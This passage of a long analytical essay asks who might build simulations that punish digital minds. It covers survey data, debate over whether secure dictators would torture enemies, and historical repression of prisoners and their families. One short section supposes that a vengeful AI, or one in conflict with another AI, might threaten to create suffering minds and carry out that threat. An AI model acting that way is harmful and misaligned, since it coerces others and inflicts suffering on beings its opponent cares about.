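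The headline figure counts only people who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in the other three countries. Most people in Britain and China are not religious, so belief in hell does not fully explain the answers.

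The correlations give more evidence about who might become a builder. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of answers are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a sadism scale chosen because none of its questions mention people deserving to suffer. Its correlations with several questions about fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest, 0.37, was with the view that society should always enforce the respondent's core principles, whether or not others agree. The correlation with belief in sources of absolute truth that nobody should doubt was 0.32.

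These correlations are modest. Squaring them gives a rough idea of the overlap, about 6% for sadism and 7% to 14% for the fanaticism questions. These figures are too close to show that fanatics are more likely than sadists to build punishment simulations, and some respondents were probably both. Respondents who tend to agree with any survey statement would also raise all the correlations.

The paper reports other problems. Some respondents may have treated the question as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents passed the checks for inclusion. Among those who did, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 10.5% also gave matching answers to the other two questions. The participants were online volunteers rather than representative samples of their countries, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions.

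The respondents also had no power to do what they endorsed, and agreeing with a sentence is much easier than running a prison. The paper argues that powerful AI could narrow this gap, since its owner might only have to say what he wanted. That is possible, but a ruler would still have more time to think about the order than somebody hurrying through a paid questionnaire.

### Believers led by someone who enjoys it

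Some argue that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits. Narcissism may lead a man to invent a doctrine or put his name on an old one. His followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and their loyalty can keep them from seeing what he is like. The doctrine also lets a sadist believe he is virtuous while he enjoys hurting people.

A leader who was both a sadist and a fanatic would have a personal reason to keep his enemies alive and a moral reason to punish people he would never see. A sadist who wasn't a fanatic might want only a few victims to watch, and a fanatic who wasn't a sadist might prefer to kill his enemies. A leader with both traits would also have followers willing to do the work. Very few people may fit this description, but the traits tend to occur together, so the combination is more common than it would be if they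 were unrelated.

The later essay says that many fanatics commit horrific acts out of sincere moral conviction, but its best-known examples of fanatics in power are men who probably also had a taste for cruelty. Hitler, Stalin and Mao appear on the earlier list of malevolent rulers, and their regimes account for much of the death toll that the essay attributes to fanatics. This makes the historical evidence harder to interpret, because the same victims count as evidence for both theories. Fanatical movements under leaders without dark traits would make it easier to tell the theories apart.

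Whether the punishment continued after the leader died might depend on the motive for it. If he had kept the prisoners for his own enjoyment, a successor who took no pleasure in their pain could end it. But a successor who had learned from the movement that they deserved it might think releasing them was a crime.

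## The case that secure rulers would have little reason to punish

Habryka doubts that many rulers would still want their enemies to suffer after winning, as sadists and fanatics are thought to. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, he imagines a Putin who faces no threat to his rule and can learn any fact he likes. He wrote in the comments that he was at least 90% confident this Putin would choose a good future.

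"Good" here mainly means better than an empty universe or a future shaped by an AI with inhuman values. Habryka draws this comparison in response to the argument that America must race ahead because an AI loyal to Xi Jinping would be a disaster. He would rather have some human win that race than nobody. He thinks that even dictators have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty they share with most of humanity, and that most of them, given a universe to fill, would fill it with people living good lives. He does not claim that every mind becomes kind as it becomes wiser.

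### Five arguments

Habryka's reasons for expecting little punishment are these:

1. Rulers are cruel mostly because they would lose power if they were not.
2. The contest for power selects mainly for competence, and much less for malice.
3. People exaggerate how evil their enemies are, so they overestimate how many foreign rulers would torture anyone for its own sake.
4. A hated enemy is one person, and making trillions of copies of him takes an unusual mix of beliefs.
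5. Minds broken enough to want those copies rarely hold power.

Rulers might also create people for reasons other than punishment, such as to have admirers or opponents to defeat. He thinks an admirer designed only to admire would probably be unable to suffer, just as the ideal cow for meat production would be a pile of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing. This argument does not apply to punishment, because a mind designed to be punished would need to be able to suffer.

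### Why dictators need to be cruel

The claim that power requires cruelty rests on a theory that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) set out for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook*. They assume that leaders do whatever keeps them in power, and that what keeps them there depends on how many people they have to keep happy. A leader's winning coalition is the group of supporters he cannot do without, and the selectorate is the larger pool he picks them from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that an American president needs a winning coalition of about 35 million voters. When they asked about North Korea under Kim Jong-il, people disagreed about whether seven men mattered or eight.

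*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates the formal model, in which a leader spends pg + Wz and revenue has to cover that total. The amount of public goods, such as roads, is g, and p is their price. W is the number of people in the coalition, and z is the private reward each of them gets. A leader with a coalition of eight can make each member very rich and neglect the roads, but a leader with a coalition of 35 million cannot afford a worthwhile bribe for each supporter, so he builds roads.

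A ruler with a small coalition taxes everyone else heavily to pay it, which gives the public a reason to revolt. His supporters might also back a challenger who promises them more. Torture makes both kinds of disloyalty more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think Muammar Gaddafi lost Libya partly because he was too good to his people. He loosened control of the press, educated more Libyans than an oil economy needed and reduced torture, and people concluded that rebelling had become less risky. (NATO also intervened against him.)

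A ruler can also become trapped in repression even if he doesn't enjoy hurting people. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a rational dictator who represses the opposition and so faces fewer challengers. But if someone overthrows him, the new leader is more likely to have him killed, because a man known for repression would be dangerous if he returned. He then has more to fear from losing power, so he has more reason to repress again. He also starts choosing advisers who are too incompetent to judge when betraying him would benefit them, and they give him bad advice.

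*Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the coalition theory, uses Leopold II of Belgium as its main example. During his reign, Belgian workers gained the right to strike and children gained protection from factory work. In the Congo, which he controlled through a mercenary force, he ran a system of forced labour under which torture was common and millions died. According to the theory, he treated the two populations differently because he needed the support of many Belgians and hardly any Congolese. A reader of the overview suggested another explanation, that some people do monstrous things only to victims they consider permissible. Leopold's record fits both explanations. If the theory is right, a secure ruler would have no need to hurt simulated enemies, but if the reader is right, he might consider them the most permissible victims of all.

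Some broader evidence supports the theory. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu find that dictatorships with strong institutions grow about as fast as democracies, while those built around one man do worse, through some combination of low investment, poor public goods and conflict. This suggests that the breadth of a ruler's support affects how he governs. However, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, questions whether "coalition" and "selectorate" are useful concepts in regimes that have no meaningful formal rules for replacing a leader, which are often the regimes that matter most for this report.

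### What changes when AI replaces the coalition

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) both point out that AI could end a dictator's dependence on his supporters and security services.

Suppose a dictator values staying in power at $100 billion. He pays each of the eight generals who could remove him $500 million a year, but he still has a 10% chance of losing power this year. A campaign of arrests and torture would cost $2 billion and cut that chance to 2%. A reduction of eight percentage points is worth $8 billion to him, so he orders the campaign even if he finds it distasteful.

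Now suppose obedient AI systems do the work of the generals and their soldiers, and his chance of losing power falls to 0.1%. If torture still removed four-fifths of the risk, the benefit would be worth only $80 million, far less than the $2 billion it costs. A dictator who cared only about security would end the campaign. This is the strongest version of the sceptical case because it does not require him to become a better person.

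The same example also shows the case's weakest point, which is that a secure dictator could punish people simply because he wants to. He no longer pays the generals or the torturers, so he has another $6 billion a year, minus whatever the AI costs. In the coalition theory, a leader can spend any surplus however he likes. The theory explains what he does under pressure, but it deliberately leaves out personality and ideology, so it gives little basis for predicting what he would do for himself. If simulating an enemy cost $1 million a year, he would only have to want that more than anything else he could buy with the money.

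Habryka fills this gap with a judgement about Putin's character. He is fairly sure that Putin enjoys adoration and respect, which do not require his admirers to suffer, and that he does not enjoy faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. This is plausible, but the coalition theory does not support it. One commenter pointed out that plenty of people enjoy making others afraid, which is different from enjoying their respect.

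*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, offers some evidence that repression increases as power becomes concentrated in the ruler. The survival argument would predict less repression if having fewer checks made a ruler safer. But a personalist dictator can still be overthrown, and Egorov and Sonin's model suggests why he might fear this more.

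*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the technology crosses borders easily and a state cannot threaten an AI agent with prison or count on its loyalty as it might with a person. If this is right, the dictator in the example keeps his old reasons for cruelty even after he has replaced his generals. Habryka's argument is about a ruler who has already won, so it would not apply to this dictator.

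### Competence, propaganda and broken minds

Habryka measures selection for power in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of Russia's roughly 140 million takes about 27 bits. He guesses that Putin is around the 90th percentile for evil, which would account for just over three bits. The other 24 or so would have to come from competence, luck and knowing the right people.

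The arithmetic is sound, but it treats competence and malice as separate traits. A commenter replied that reaching the top of a dictatorship mostly takes skill at stopping rivals from joining forces, and that Stalin did this through his paranoia. A trait like that could count as both competence and malice. This objection is more convincing for ruthlessness than for sadism.

Nations nearly always portray enemy leaders as villains, whatever the leaders are like, which is a good reason to distrust any particular story about a foreign ruler. Habryka compares this with true-crime podcasts, which he thinks routinely overstate the depravity of the people they cover. A commenter who agreed with him said that atrocity propaganda has a poor record of accuracy even when trusted institutions endorse it, but named Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret-police chief, as an exception. Habryka also says that people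 tend to think their own leaders are just. So anyone who lowers their estimate of the danger from Putin or Xi should probably raise it for whoever governs at home.

He also doubts that fanatics can do a ruler's job. He argues that someone who holds a top position against competitors can't be very broken. This is hard to reconcile with Hitler's twelve years in power, though Habryka could answer that Hitler's convictions helped destroy him. But a ruler with an obedient AI might survive similar mistakes.

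In the comments, Habryka attacked the long essay on ideological fanaticism for describing fanatics as people without doubts but estimating their number from support for ideological violence. By his reading, the essay counts more than 500 million people as fanatics. He thinks the true number is at least a thousand times smaller, because most apparent fanatics soften once the people around them do. A defender replied that the essay openly uses a proxy, and that a small number of true fanatics would be enough if they controlled a state. Habryka seems right that support for violence is a poor measure of whether someone can change their mind, but the defender's point still holds because the fear has always been about a few people with a great deal of power.

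### One Bob or a trillion

The argument about copies does not rule out a ruler torturing his existing enemies, or claim that this is unlikely. Habryka writes that a ruler who really hates Bob can keep him on Earth and torture him for eternity, and can do the same to thousands of other enemies. Habryka says this would not outweigh the good in the rest of the universe unless the ruler also created new people to torture.

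He says that to want a trillion Bobs, a ruler would need to take "an opinionated bet on decision-theory" and an oddly enlightened view of other people's values. He does not explain this, but he may mean that the ruler would have to believe that hurting a copy also hurts Bob, perhaps because Bob would care what happened to his copies. Most people who hate someone have never thought about this. One commenter objected that somebody who wanted more suffering would not need any theory, and others replied that someone with an obsessive hatred might never be satisfied with one victim.

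If the argument works, it shows that punishment on the scale of an s-risk is less likely, but it does not rule out a prison holding a thousand digital enemies.

The commenters disagreed about the moral question of whether a good universe could outweigh that prison. Habryka asked one of them to imagine a wonderful life interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Almost anyone would accept that life, and he thinks the real ratio of good to bad would be even more favourable. The commenter replied that this comparison assumes that endless torture is just many very short tortures added together, and that happiness in some people's lives can make up for agony in someone else's. Both assumptions are disputable, and a person who rejects either could accept everything Habryka says about dictators and still think the future he describes is worse than an empty one.

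### What Habryka concedes

The ruler in Habryka's argument thinks with the help of a powerful AI that is substantially aligned with him. The AI would tell him when a plan was stupid by his own standards. Habryka says that most worlds in which Putin ended up in charge would probably be "much dumber than that", and that his argument does not cover those. This is a large exception. The dictator Egorov and Sonin describe has spent years replacing people who could give him good advice, and he might not want it from his AI either.

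Habryka also accepts that the problem becomes much harder if a ruler wants torture for its own sake, rather than merely hating particular people. He thinks such rulers are extremely rare and puts the chance that Putin is one at about 3%. That is a guess, and a 3% chance of a permanent catastrophe would still be alarming. He also doesn't want to give the future to whoever gets there first, because he would prefer a process that represents many people and thinks rewarding the fastest racer would encourage reckless races. He advises worrying much less about a bad person being in charge than about a future with nothing of value in it.

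### Other possible builders

Rulers may also not be the main danger because other actors may be more likely to build a punishment simulation. One such actor is an AI that competition has made sadistic or, as the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests, vengeful. An AI without these motives could also cause suffering if that served its goals. In a conflict with another AI, for example, it might threaten to create suffering minds that its opponent cared about, then carry out the threat so that its next one would be believed. This would be coercion rather than punishment, but the victims would be no better off.

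Habryka thinks large-scale suffering is much less likely in a future run by AIs than in one run by a bad human ruler. He expects the AIs to agree to stop competing, because they would all prefer that and would be better than humans at negotiating. A commenter was less hopeful, because whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on the other parties, and a few belligerent ones can make it much harder for everyone else. Neither had evidence about systems this advanced. Most of Habryka's arguments are about human beings and how they come to power, so they don't apply to AI rulers.

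Several of these reasons do not apply to private sadists either. Someone with a computer at home does not have to win a power struggle or hold a coalition together, so nothing selects him for competence or a sound mind. Some people already do cruel things for no gain. A commenter mentioned people who post seizure-triggering images on epilepsy forums because they find it funny. If conscious software became cheap and one adult in ten million wanted to torment it, that would be several hundred people worldwide.

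If the technology became cheap, private sadists would probably be the most likely to build at least one punishment simulation. Most of their simulations would be small, though, and governments could try to stop them, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy. A conflict between AIs could cause far more suffering, but it might have little to do with punishment. A ruler is less likely than a private sadist to build a punishment simulation, but he could use a whole country's computers, and nobody would be able to arrest him.

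## What regimes that punished opponents and their families were trying to achieve

Sadists, fanatics and frightened rulers can all fill a prison, so the number of prisoners is poor evidence of which kind of ruler put them there. How a regime treated its prisoners, and when it stopped, is better evidence. Five questions help to separate instrumental from intrinsic cruelty:

- *Did enough people know about it for it to deter anyone?* Cruelty that nobody hears of frightens nobody. But governments have other reasons for secrecy. When the French army tortured prisoners in Algeria, and when the CIA did so after 2001, democratic governments had voters and courts to hide it from, and their stated aim was information.
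- *Did it go on after the prisoner confessed?* An interrogator who wants a confession can stop once he has it. He may want more names, so a few extra weeks prove little, but extra years are harder to explain.
- *Did it reach people who could do no harm?* A baby cannot plot, though a regime may still hurt a baby to control its father.
- *Did it cost the regime anything?* A ruler who goes on hurting people when it damages him probably wants to hurt them, unless he has misjudged the cost or is afraid of something worse.
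- *Did the ruler follow it personally?* He might do so because he enjoys it, or because he does not trust his police.

None of these questions settles a case alone, and in most of the cases below the answers point in different directions.

### The wives of Soviet "traitors"

On 15 August 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of Stalin's secret police (the NKVD), signed Order No. 00486, which required his officers to arrest the wives of men whom military courts had convicted as traitors. *The Forgotten Five Per Cent* (Ilic, 2006) reports that the penalty was five to eight years in a labour camp, and that the order also covered common-law wives and any divorced wives who had known of a husband's supposed crimes and failed to report him. The NKVD put many of the children in homes it ran.

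A wife who had denounced her husband escaped arrest, which gave other wives a reason to inform. Officers also could not arrest women who were pregnant, breastfeeding, seriously ill or old, although they kept watch on them and were supposed to arrest the sick ones once they recovered. This willingness to wait suggests that the women's suffering was not an end in itself.

Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, was still defending the arrests in interviews in the 1980s. He said the regime had to isolate the families, or they would have spread complaints. He had an obvious interest in making the policy sound reasonable, but what happened after the arrests fits his account fairly well.

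The NKVD soon applied the order to wives of people it had seized in its campaigns against Poles and other national groups, and the prisons and orphanages overflowed. In November 1937 Yezhov told his officers to exile these wives instead of sending them to camps. A memorandum to Stalin in October 1938 reported more than 18,000 arrests under the order, over 3,000 of them in Moscow, and recommended scaling the operation down. Two days later a new order restricted arrests to wives who had themselves helped their husbands, and required the police to gather evidence of a wife's opinions before arresting her.

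The figure of 18,000 undercounts the families who suffered. In December 1937 the police in Kiev alone reported resettling 12,349 wives and 18,951 children under the various campaigns. Nobody knows how many of the wives the NKVD shot. Ilic estimates that women made up 3.5% to 5% of the people executed in 1937 and 1938, or roughly 24,000 to 34,000, and many of them were nuns, single women or members of banned parties. Marriage and motherhood seem to have given ordinary women some protection. The regime mostly locked up or exiled wives, and killed people it regarded as enemies in their own right.

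This looks like instrumental cruelty. The regime hurt harmless people, but it rewarded wives who cooperated, and it cut back when it ran out of room for prisoners. However, a regime that could store its prisoners as software might not run out of room so soon, and the archives cannot show what Yezhov would have done with unlimited space.

### Wives of men who kept their jobs

Stalin also had the wives of some of his closest colleagues arrested while the husbands went on working for him. The police arrested the wife of Mikhail Kalinin, the Soviet head of state, in October 1938 and held her for about seven years. They executed Bronislava Poskrebysheva, the wife of Stalin's personal secretary. When her husband protested at her arrest, Stalin offered to find him another wife. Poskrebyshev stayed in his post until 1953. Molotov's wife went to prison in 1949 and then to a camp.

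*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) suggests that Stalin had his deputies' relatives arrested to test the deputies' loyalty. Deterrence is a poor explanation, since these men had not rebelled. Molotov at first refused to vote for his wife's arrest and then gave in. When the police arrested the brother of another deputy, Lazar Kaganovich, Kaganovich said it was none of his business. Stalin might have thought that a man who kept serving him after that was unlikely to join a plot against him.

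Imprisoning a colleague's wife gives him a reason to want the ruler dead as well as a reason to fear him. She can serve as a hostage only while she is alive, so this cannot explain Poskrebysheva's execution. Stalin's remark about another wife sounds as if he enjoyed having power over somebody. These cases are the hardest part of the Soviet evidence to explain without some intrinsic cruelty, but they are very few compared with the thousands of punished women whom he never met.

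### Relatives of the July plotters

On 20 July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler. Five days later Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told army officers that under old Germanic law a traitor's whole clan was liable because its blood was bad, and that this blood would be "exterminated". Germans called punishing relatives in this way *Sippenhaft*, or kin liability. The Buchenwald Memorial notes that it was illegal even in the Third Reich, and that the Nazi leaders pursued relatives whether or not they had known of the plot.

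*Sippenhaft, Terror and Fear in Nazi Germany* (Loeffel, 2007) cites an estimate that 180 relatives were taken, among them grandparents and babies a few weeks old. A special camp at Bad Sachsa held up to 44 children under new names, mostly apart from their brothers and sisters, possibly so that other families could adopt them. A local party chief pressed for the arrest of an 85-year-old great-uncle of Claus von Stauffenberg, who had planted the bomb. The great-uncle died in solitary confinement that November.

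Himmler's treatment of the families suggests that he did not really believe in traitor blood, since that belief would have given him no reason to stop punishing them. The authorities released many of the wives within about three months, and by the end of October only 18 children remained in the camp. They never arrested the families of several well-known conspirators, including Count von Moltke and Admiral Canaris. On 27 August Himmler appointed an SS official to pay maintenance to the families of men the court had executed, and some families got their houses back.

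Loeffel offers two explanations. The first, which Loeffel says is very hard to prove, is that arresting German women and children was unpopular with influential people. An admiral, the finance minister and the widow of a famous naval commander all wrote letters to free relatives or friends' relatives. The second is that rumour had already made people fear for their families. When American troops captured Aachen in October 1944, the city's German commander, Colonel Wilck, at first refused to sign an unconditional surrender because he feared for his family. He told his interrogators he knew for certain that the regime had executed the family of Field Marshal von Witzleben, one of the plotters, but as far as Loeffel can tell, it had not even arrested them.

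Army commanders kept threatening soldiers' families until the end of the war, but carried out very few of these threats. In a sample of 3,001 military court cases from Austrian archives, 35 possibly involved family punishment. The threats still worked on some soldiers. One captured sergeant had carried an Allied pass guaranteeing his safety if he surrendered, but was too worried about his family to use it.

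This is good evidence that a regime can deter people with punishments it hardly ever carries out, so a threat to simulate a dissident's relatives might well work as a bluff.

But the rumours were only partly a Nazi device. In December 1944 Ernst Kaltenbrunner, the chief of the security police, issued a memorandum to suppress stories about the killing of children and old women. The leaders seem to have wanted to frighten soldiers without disgusting civilians.

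The regime was also inconsistent in ways that neither deterrence nor hatred explains well. It arrested nearly fifty relatives of men in the League of German Officers, a group of prisoners of war who made anti-Nazi propaganda for the Soviets, and held most of these relatives until the Allies arrived. It apparently left alone the families of officers who joined after July 1944, when the League was growing past 4,000 members and a deterrent would have been most useful. The regime may just have been improvising as it lost the war.

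Hitler approved the arrest of the Stauffenbergs. He is said to have repeatedly watched a film of the plotters themselves, but nothing similar suggests that he was interested in watching their widows and children suffer. A ruler's intrinsic cruelty may be limited to a few people he personally hates, even when his police arrest many more.

### What a regime gains from punishing relatives

Living relatives were useful to these regimes as hostages. In June 1934 the Soviet government made it a crime to belong to the family of a serviceman who had fled abroad, with penalties of up to ten years in a camp. The law could deter others from fleeing even when the deserter himself was out of reach. A German blacksmith said in November 1943 that he kept quiet only for his wife's sake, and that the SS exploited everyone's concern for a wife or mother.

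The 1934 law can also look like substitute revenge, since the state punished the relatives it could catch in place of the person who had escaped. A government that wanted only to deter would behave in much the same way. If it kept punishing the family after it had closed the border and nobody could leave, that would suggest revenge, because there would be no escapes left to deter.

Regimes have also feared that the children of their victims would grow up to take revenge. Himmler gave this reason in October 1943 for murdering Jewish children along with their parents. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, had a saying that whoever digs up the grass must dig up the roots too, and they killed whole families.

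These motives would mostly disappear after a complete victory. Fear of revenge has caused some of the worst crimes on record because it gives regimes a reason to kill children who might later avenge their parents. But nobody with that fear would want to keep a potential avenger running on a computer, especially a copy with a new grievance.

### How a ruler could kill innocent people without hating them

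Stalin's police shot hundreds of thousands of people, many of them innocent. Gregory and colleagues show that a ruler who cared only about keeping power might have done the same, even without hatred or madness.

In their model, a share α of the population are enemies of the regime, and the ruler falls if that share exceeds a threshold θ. A more secure ruler has a higher threshold. The police label each citizen an enemy or harmless, and are right with probability ρ, which may be only slightly better than chance. The ruler then executes or imprisons people labelled as enemies until the share of real enemies in the remaining population no longer exceeds θ.

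The number of people he removes depends on how accurate the labels are. Among people labelled as enemies, the share who are enemies is s = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)). To bring the share of enemies in the remaining population down to the threshold, he must remove a share of the population equal to m = (α − θ) / (s − θ). The table gives invented cases in which one citizen in ten is an enemy.

| Police accuracy (ρ) | Enemies he can tolerate (θ) | Population removed (m) | Innocent share of those removed |
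|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 70% | 8% | 15.9% | 79% |
| 70% | 9% | 8.6% | 79% |
| 70% | 10% | none | – |

In the third case, the ruler removes more people than there are enemies in the country. He knows that most of the people he removes are innocent, but he removes them all because his police cannot tell him which ones are. In the last case, he can tolerate every enemy he has, so he removes nobody.

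Some of what Stalin said fits this reasoning. He told the party that the purge would achieve its goal even if only 5% of those killed were truly enemies. Officials had worried about mistakes in his earlier campaign against wealthier peasants, who were relatively easy to identify because they owned livestock. In 1930 the leadership complained that local activists were seizing the property of peasants of moderate means. In 1937 and 1938 relatives of arrested people sent prosecutors 50,000 to 60,000 letters of protest a month, and officials mostly ignored them. The police executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested in 1930, compared with 85% in 1937.

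The model gives a reason not to treat a large number of innocent victims as proof of sadism. It also supports the idea that secure rulers have less reason to be cruel. But it assumes that the ruler wants only to stay in power, so it can't be used to detect a wish to hurt people. The economists had only three waves of repression to compare, which they say is too few for a statistical test. They also had to judge in retrospect how secure Stalin felt. They describe him as more secure in 1937 than in 1930, but also list 1937 among his periods of high insecurity. Because the inputs depend so much on judgment, the model could fit many different histories. The published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011), still concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are not his enemies.

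The ruler in the model also gains nothing from anybody's pain. Execution and a long prison term are equally good to him if they remove the same person. He might build an enormous surveillance system, which would reduce the number of innocent people he killed, but he would have no use for a punishment simulation.

### The generals

In the army purge of 1937–38, Stalin's police arrested more than half of about 1,860 Soviet officers of general rank and executed at least 780 of them, three years before Germany invaded. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, collected the officers' biographies and found that those with foreign contacts and members of some ethnic minorities, especially Latvians, were most at risk. Among officers of the same rank, younger ones were also more likely to become victims. Zakharov and Sonin take youth as a sign of ability, because a man who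 reaches a high rank early has usually done so on merit. In 1941, when the army badly needed good commanders, younger officers were also more likely to be promoted.

Zakharov and Sonin infer that Stalin went after his most competent officers. An able general was the best defence against Germany but also the person most likely to succeed in a coup. They find that the arrests did not spread much from a commander to his subordinates, whereas they would have if the police had been tracing an actual conspiracy. Many former subordinates of Marshal Tukhachevsky, the most famous victim, survived. This suggests that Stalin wanted to prevent future plots.

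Age is only a rough measure of competence, and the link between the purge and the defeats of 1941 is a correlation. Still, the case shows why it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a purge was worth the harm to the dictator who ordered it. A dictator may accept terrible harm to his country to make himself slightly safer. One would have to know how much he feared a coup before calling that irrational or attributing it to a love of cruelty.

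### Prisons that outsiders could not see

Terror is harder to explain as a warning when the regime keeps it secret. The Khmer Rouge hid S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, from most Cambodians. The prison held at least 12,000 people, and more than 18,000 by some counts. Almost none survived. Interrogators tortured prisoners into writing confessions that named accomplices, and the staff killed the prisoners once the confessions were complete.

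So the torture had an end point, and senior leaders read the documents it produced. This suggests the leaders wanted information about plots, most of them imaginary, and then wanted the supposed plotters dead. Individual guards may have enjoyed the work, but a prison that kills people as soon as it has their confessions is a poor model for one that would keep them alive to suffer.

A United Nations commission of inquiry estimated in 2014 that North Korea's political prison camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. The figure is uncertain because the government denied that the camps existed, and the commission had to rely on former prisoners, guards and satellite images. Under guilt by association, the state could send up to three generations of a family to a camp for one member's offence, often for life, and some children were born in the camps.

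The families in North Korea's camps had nothing to confess, and their punishment had no planned end. In those two respects, the camps look more like intrinsic cruelty than anything in the Soviet or German records. But the prisoners also did forced labour, and North Koreans knew enough about the camps to fear them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a whole population terrorised by the threat of violence and imprisonment. The camps therefore cover part of their own cost and help keep the ruling family safe. They would show that the government wanted punishment for its own sake only if it kept offenders' grandchildren locked up even when it no longer feared its people.

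In Syria, guards secretly hanged prisoners at Saydnaya, a military prison near Damascus. Amnesty International estimated that they killed between 5,000 and 13,000 people there from 2011 to 2015. Many families heard nothing for years, and after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, relatives searched the prison for people who were already dead. The prison was notorious enough to frighten people even though individual deaths were secret, and a disappearance may frighten a family more than a known death. But the aim of frightening people does not explain everything that former prisoners describe, such as guards beating men already sentenced to die. The police state kept files on its prisoners and photographed many of the dead. Investigators now have access to far more of this material than before, and it might help them learn whether Assad wanted this cruelty or merely did not care.

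### The people who did the work

Guards and interrogators have motives of their own, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what their ruler wants. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2019) find that many secret police agents in Argentina's last period of military rule were officers with disappointing careers. They also consider whether such agents are sadists, fanatics or people acting under compulsion.

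Scharpf and Gläßel used data on all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. An officer with a poor record had little chance of promotion in the regular forces and might have to leave. The secret police offered him another route to promotion in exchange for doing work that more successful colleagues could avoid. The worse an officer had performed, the more likely he was to join, according to DW's summary of the results. DW compares this with Hannah Arendt's view of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews, as a typical bureaucrat for whom ideology was not very important.

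Service records don't show what these men felt. A mediocre officer could also be a sadist, and some may have learned to enjoy work they took for the salary. But the finding does mean that a regime can staff its torture centres without looking for people who love torture. This helps a sadistic ruler, who needs only to control promotions, but we would expect the staff to be brutal under a ruler who merely wanted results too.

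Ambitious officials can also take the cruelty further than the ruler asked. Yezhov's main order of July 1937 set regional limits totaling 75,950 executions. NKVD chiefs asked Moscow for higher targets, whereas Soviet factory managers usually asked for easier ones. The head of the Western Siberian branch had offered nearly 11,000 executions and received a limit of 5,000. The police shot about 387,000 people under this order. According to Gregory and colleagues, Stalin's Politburo approved 150,500 executions beyond the original limits, the NKVD approved about 130,000 more by itself, and some 30,000 had no approval on record. In the Perm region, officers arrested 4,142 people in a campaign against Germans, but only 390 of them were German.

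Stalin remained in control of the campaign. He met Yezhov fifteen times in July 1937, gave up his usual long holiday to supervise it, ended it with a single decree in November 1938, and later let Yezhov take the blame. Such close supervision is one sign of intrinsic cruelty, but a suspicious ruler would also supervise a campaign that gave his police so much power. If career incentives drive most of the cruelty, it should stop when the orders stop, as it largely did here. Obedient software would also stop when its orders stopped, but it would have no reason to exceed its quota.

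### Punishing the dead

Oliver Cromwell, who had ruled England after the execution of Charles I, died in 1658. On 30 January 1661, the anniversary of the king's execution, supporters of the restored monarchy hanged Cromwell's exhumed body at Tyburn and cut off its head. They put the head on a pole above Westminster Hall, where it stayed for years.

Cromwell was dead and could not confess, plot or feel anything when the restored monarchy hanged his corpse in 1661. The display helped the new government by warning living republicans and showing that the monarchy was back. But the choice of date, the anniversary of Charles I's execution, suggests that the government also wanted revenge on Cromwell, even though he was dead.

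A German case combines punishment of the dead with punishment of relatives. The son of General Olbricht, one of the July plotters, had died fighting for Germany in Russia in 1941. After the plot failed, the military commander of Dresden decided to have the son's body dug up from the military cemetery. Neither father nor son could know about it, and digging up one grave in Dresden could not have frightened many soldiers. Loeffel calls it a symbolic form of family punishment, and it is one of the few acts in his account that served no obvious purpose. The commander seems to have acted on his own authority, so the case is not evidence about Hitler.

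These episodes make it more believable that a victorious ruler would want to punish someone who was already dead, but they are weaker evidence about whether he would want that person to suffer. The men who hanged Cromwell's corpse knew it felt nothing, so people like them might be satisfied with a simulated Cromwell that felt nothing either. They might also have preferred one that could feel, since that option wasn't available to them.

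## How common sadistic and other dark traits are among rulers

A regime's treatment of its prisoners seldom shows whether its ruler enjoys cruelty. Psychologists have tried to measure that enjoyment directly, mostly in students, and a few researchers have rated political leaders' personalities from a distance. Nobody has given a trustworthy test of sadism to a representative group of rulers, so any estimate of how many are sadists has to combine studies of ordinary people with guesses about who rises to power.

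### Asking people whether they enjoy cruelty

Psychologists usually measure sadism by asking people how well certain statements describe them. The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale has ten of these statements, such as "Hurting people is exciting". Other questionnaires also cover jokes at other people's expense and watching violence.

Sadism is hard to isolate with a questionnaire. *Screening for Dark Personalities* describes how the Short Dark Tetrad was developed by testing statements on about 2,500 people, most of them students, and keeping seven for each of the four traits. The initial set included some statements like "I like to hurt people", but the answers tracked psychopathy as well as sadism. Dropping those and keeping statements about things like watching violence made the four scores easier to tell apart. Unfortunately, the dropped statements were the ones closest to what a builder of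 punishment simulations would want.

Buhler's criticism that questionnaires confuse sadism with other motives also applies to one of the retained statements, "Watching a fist-fight excites me". A president who loves boxing would get a higher sadism score than one who finds it dull.

People can also lie. In one study, the developers labeled the sadism statements "mean" so that students would be less defensive. This milder label may be enough to get honest answers from students, who have little to lose, but a politician who enjoys hurting people has good reason to deny it.

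### Two experiments with students

A questionnaire is more convincing if it predicts what people do. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) describes two experiments on psychology students, with 71 usable participants in each.

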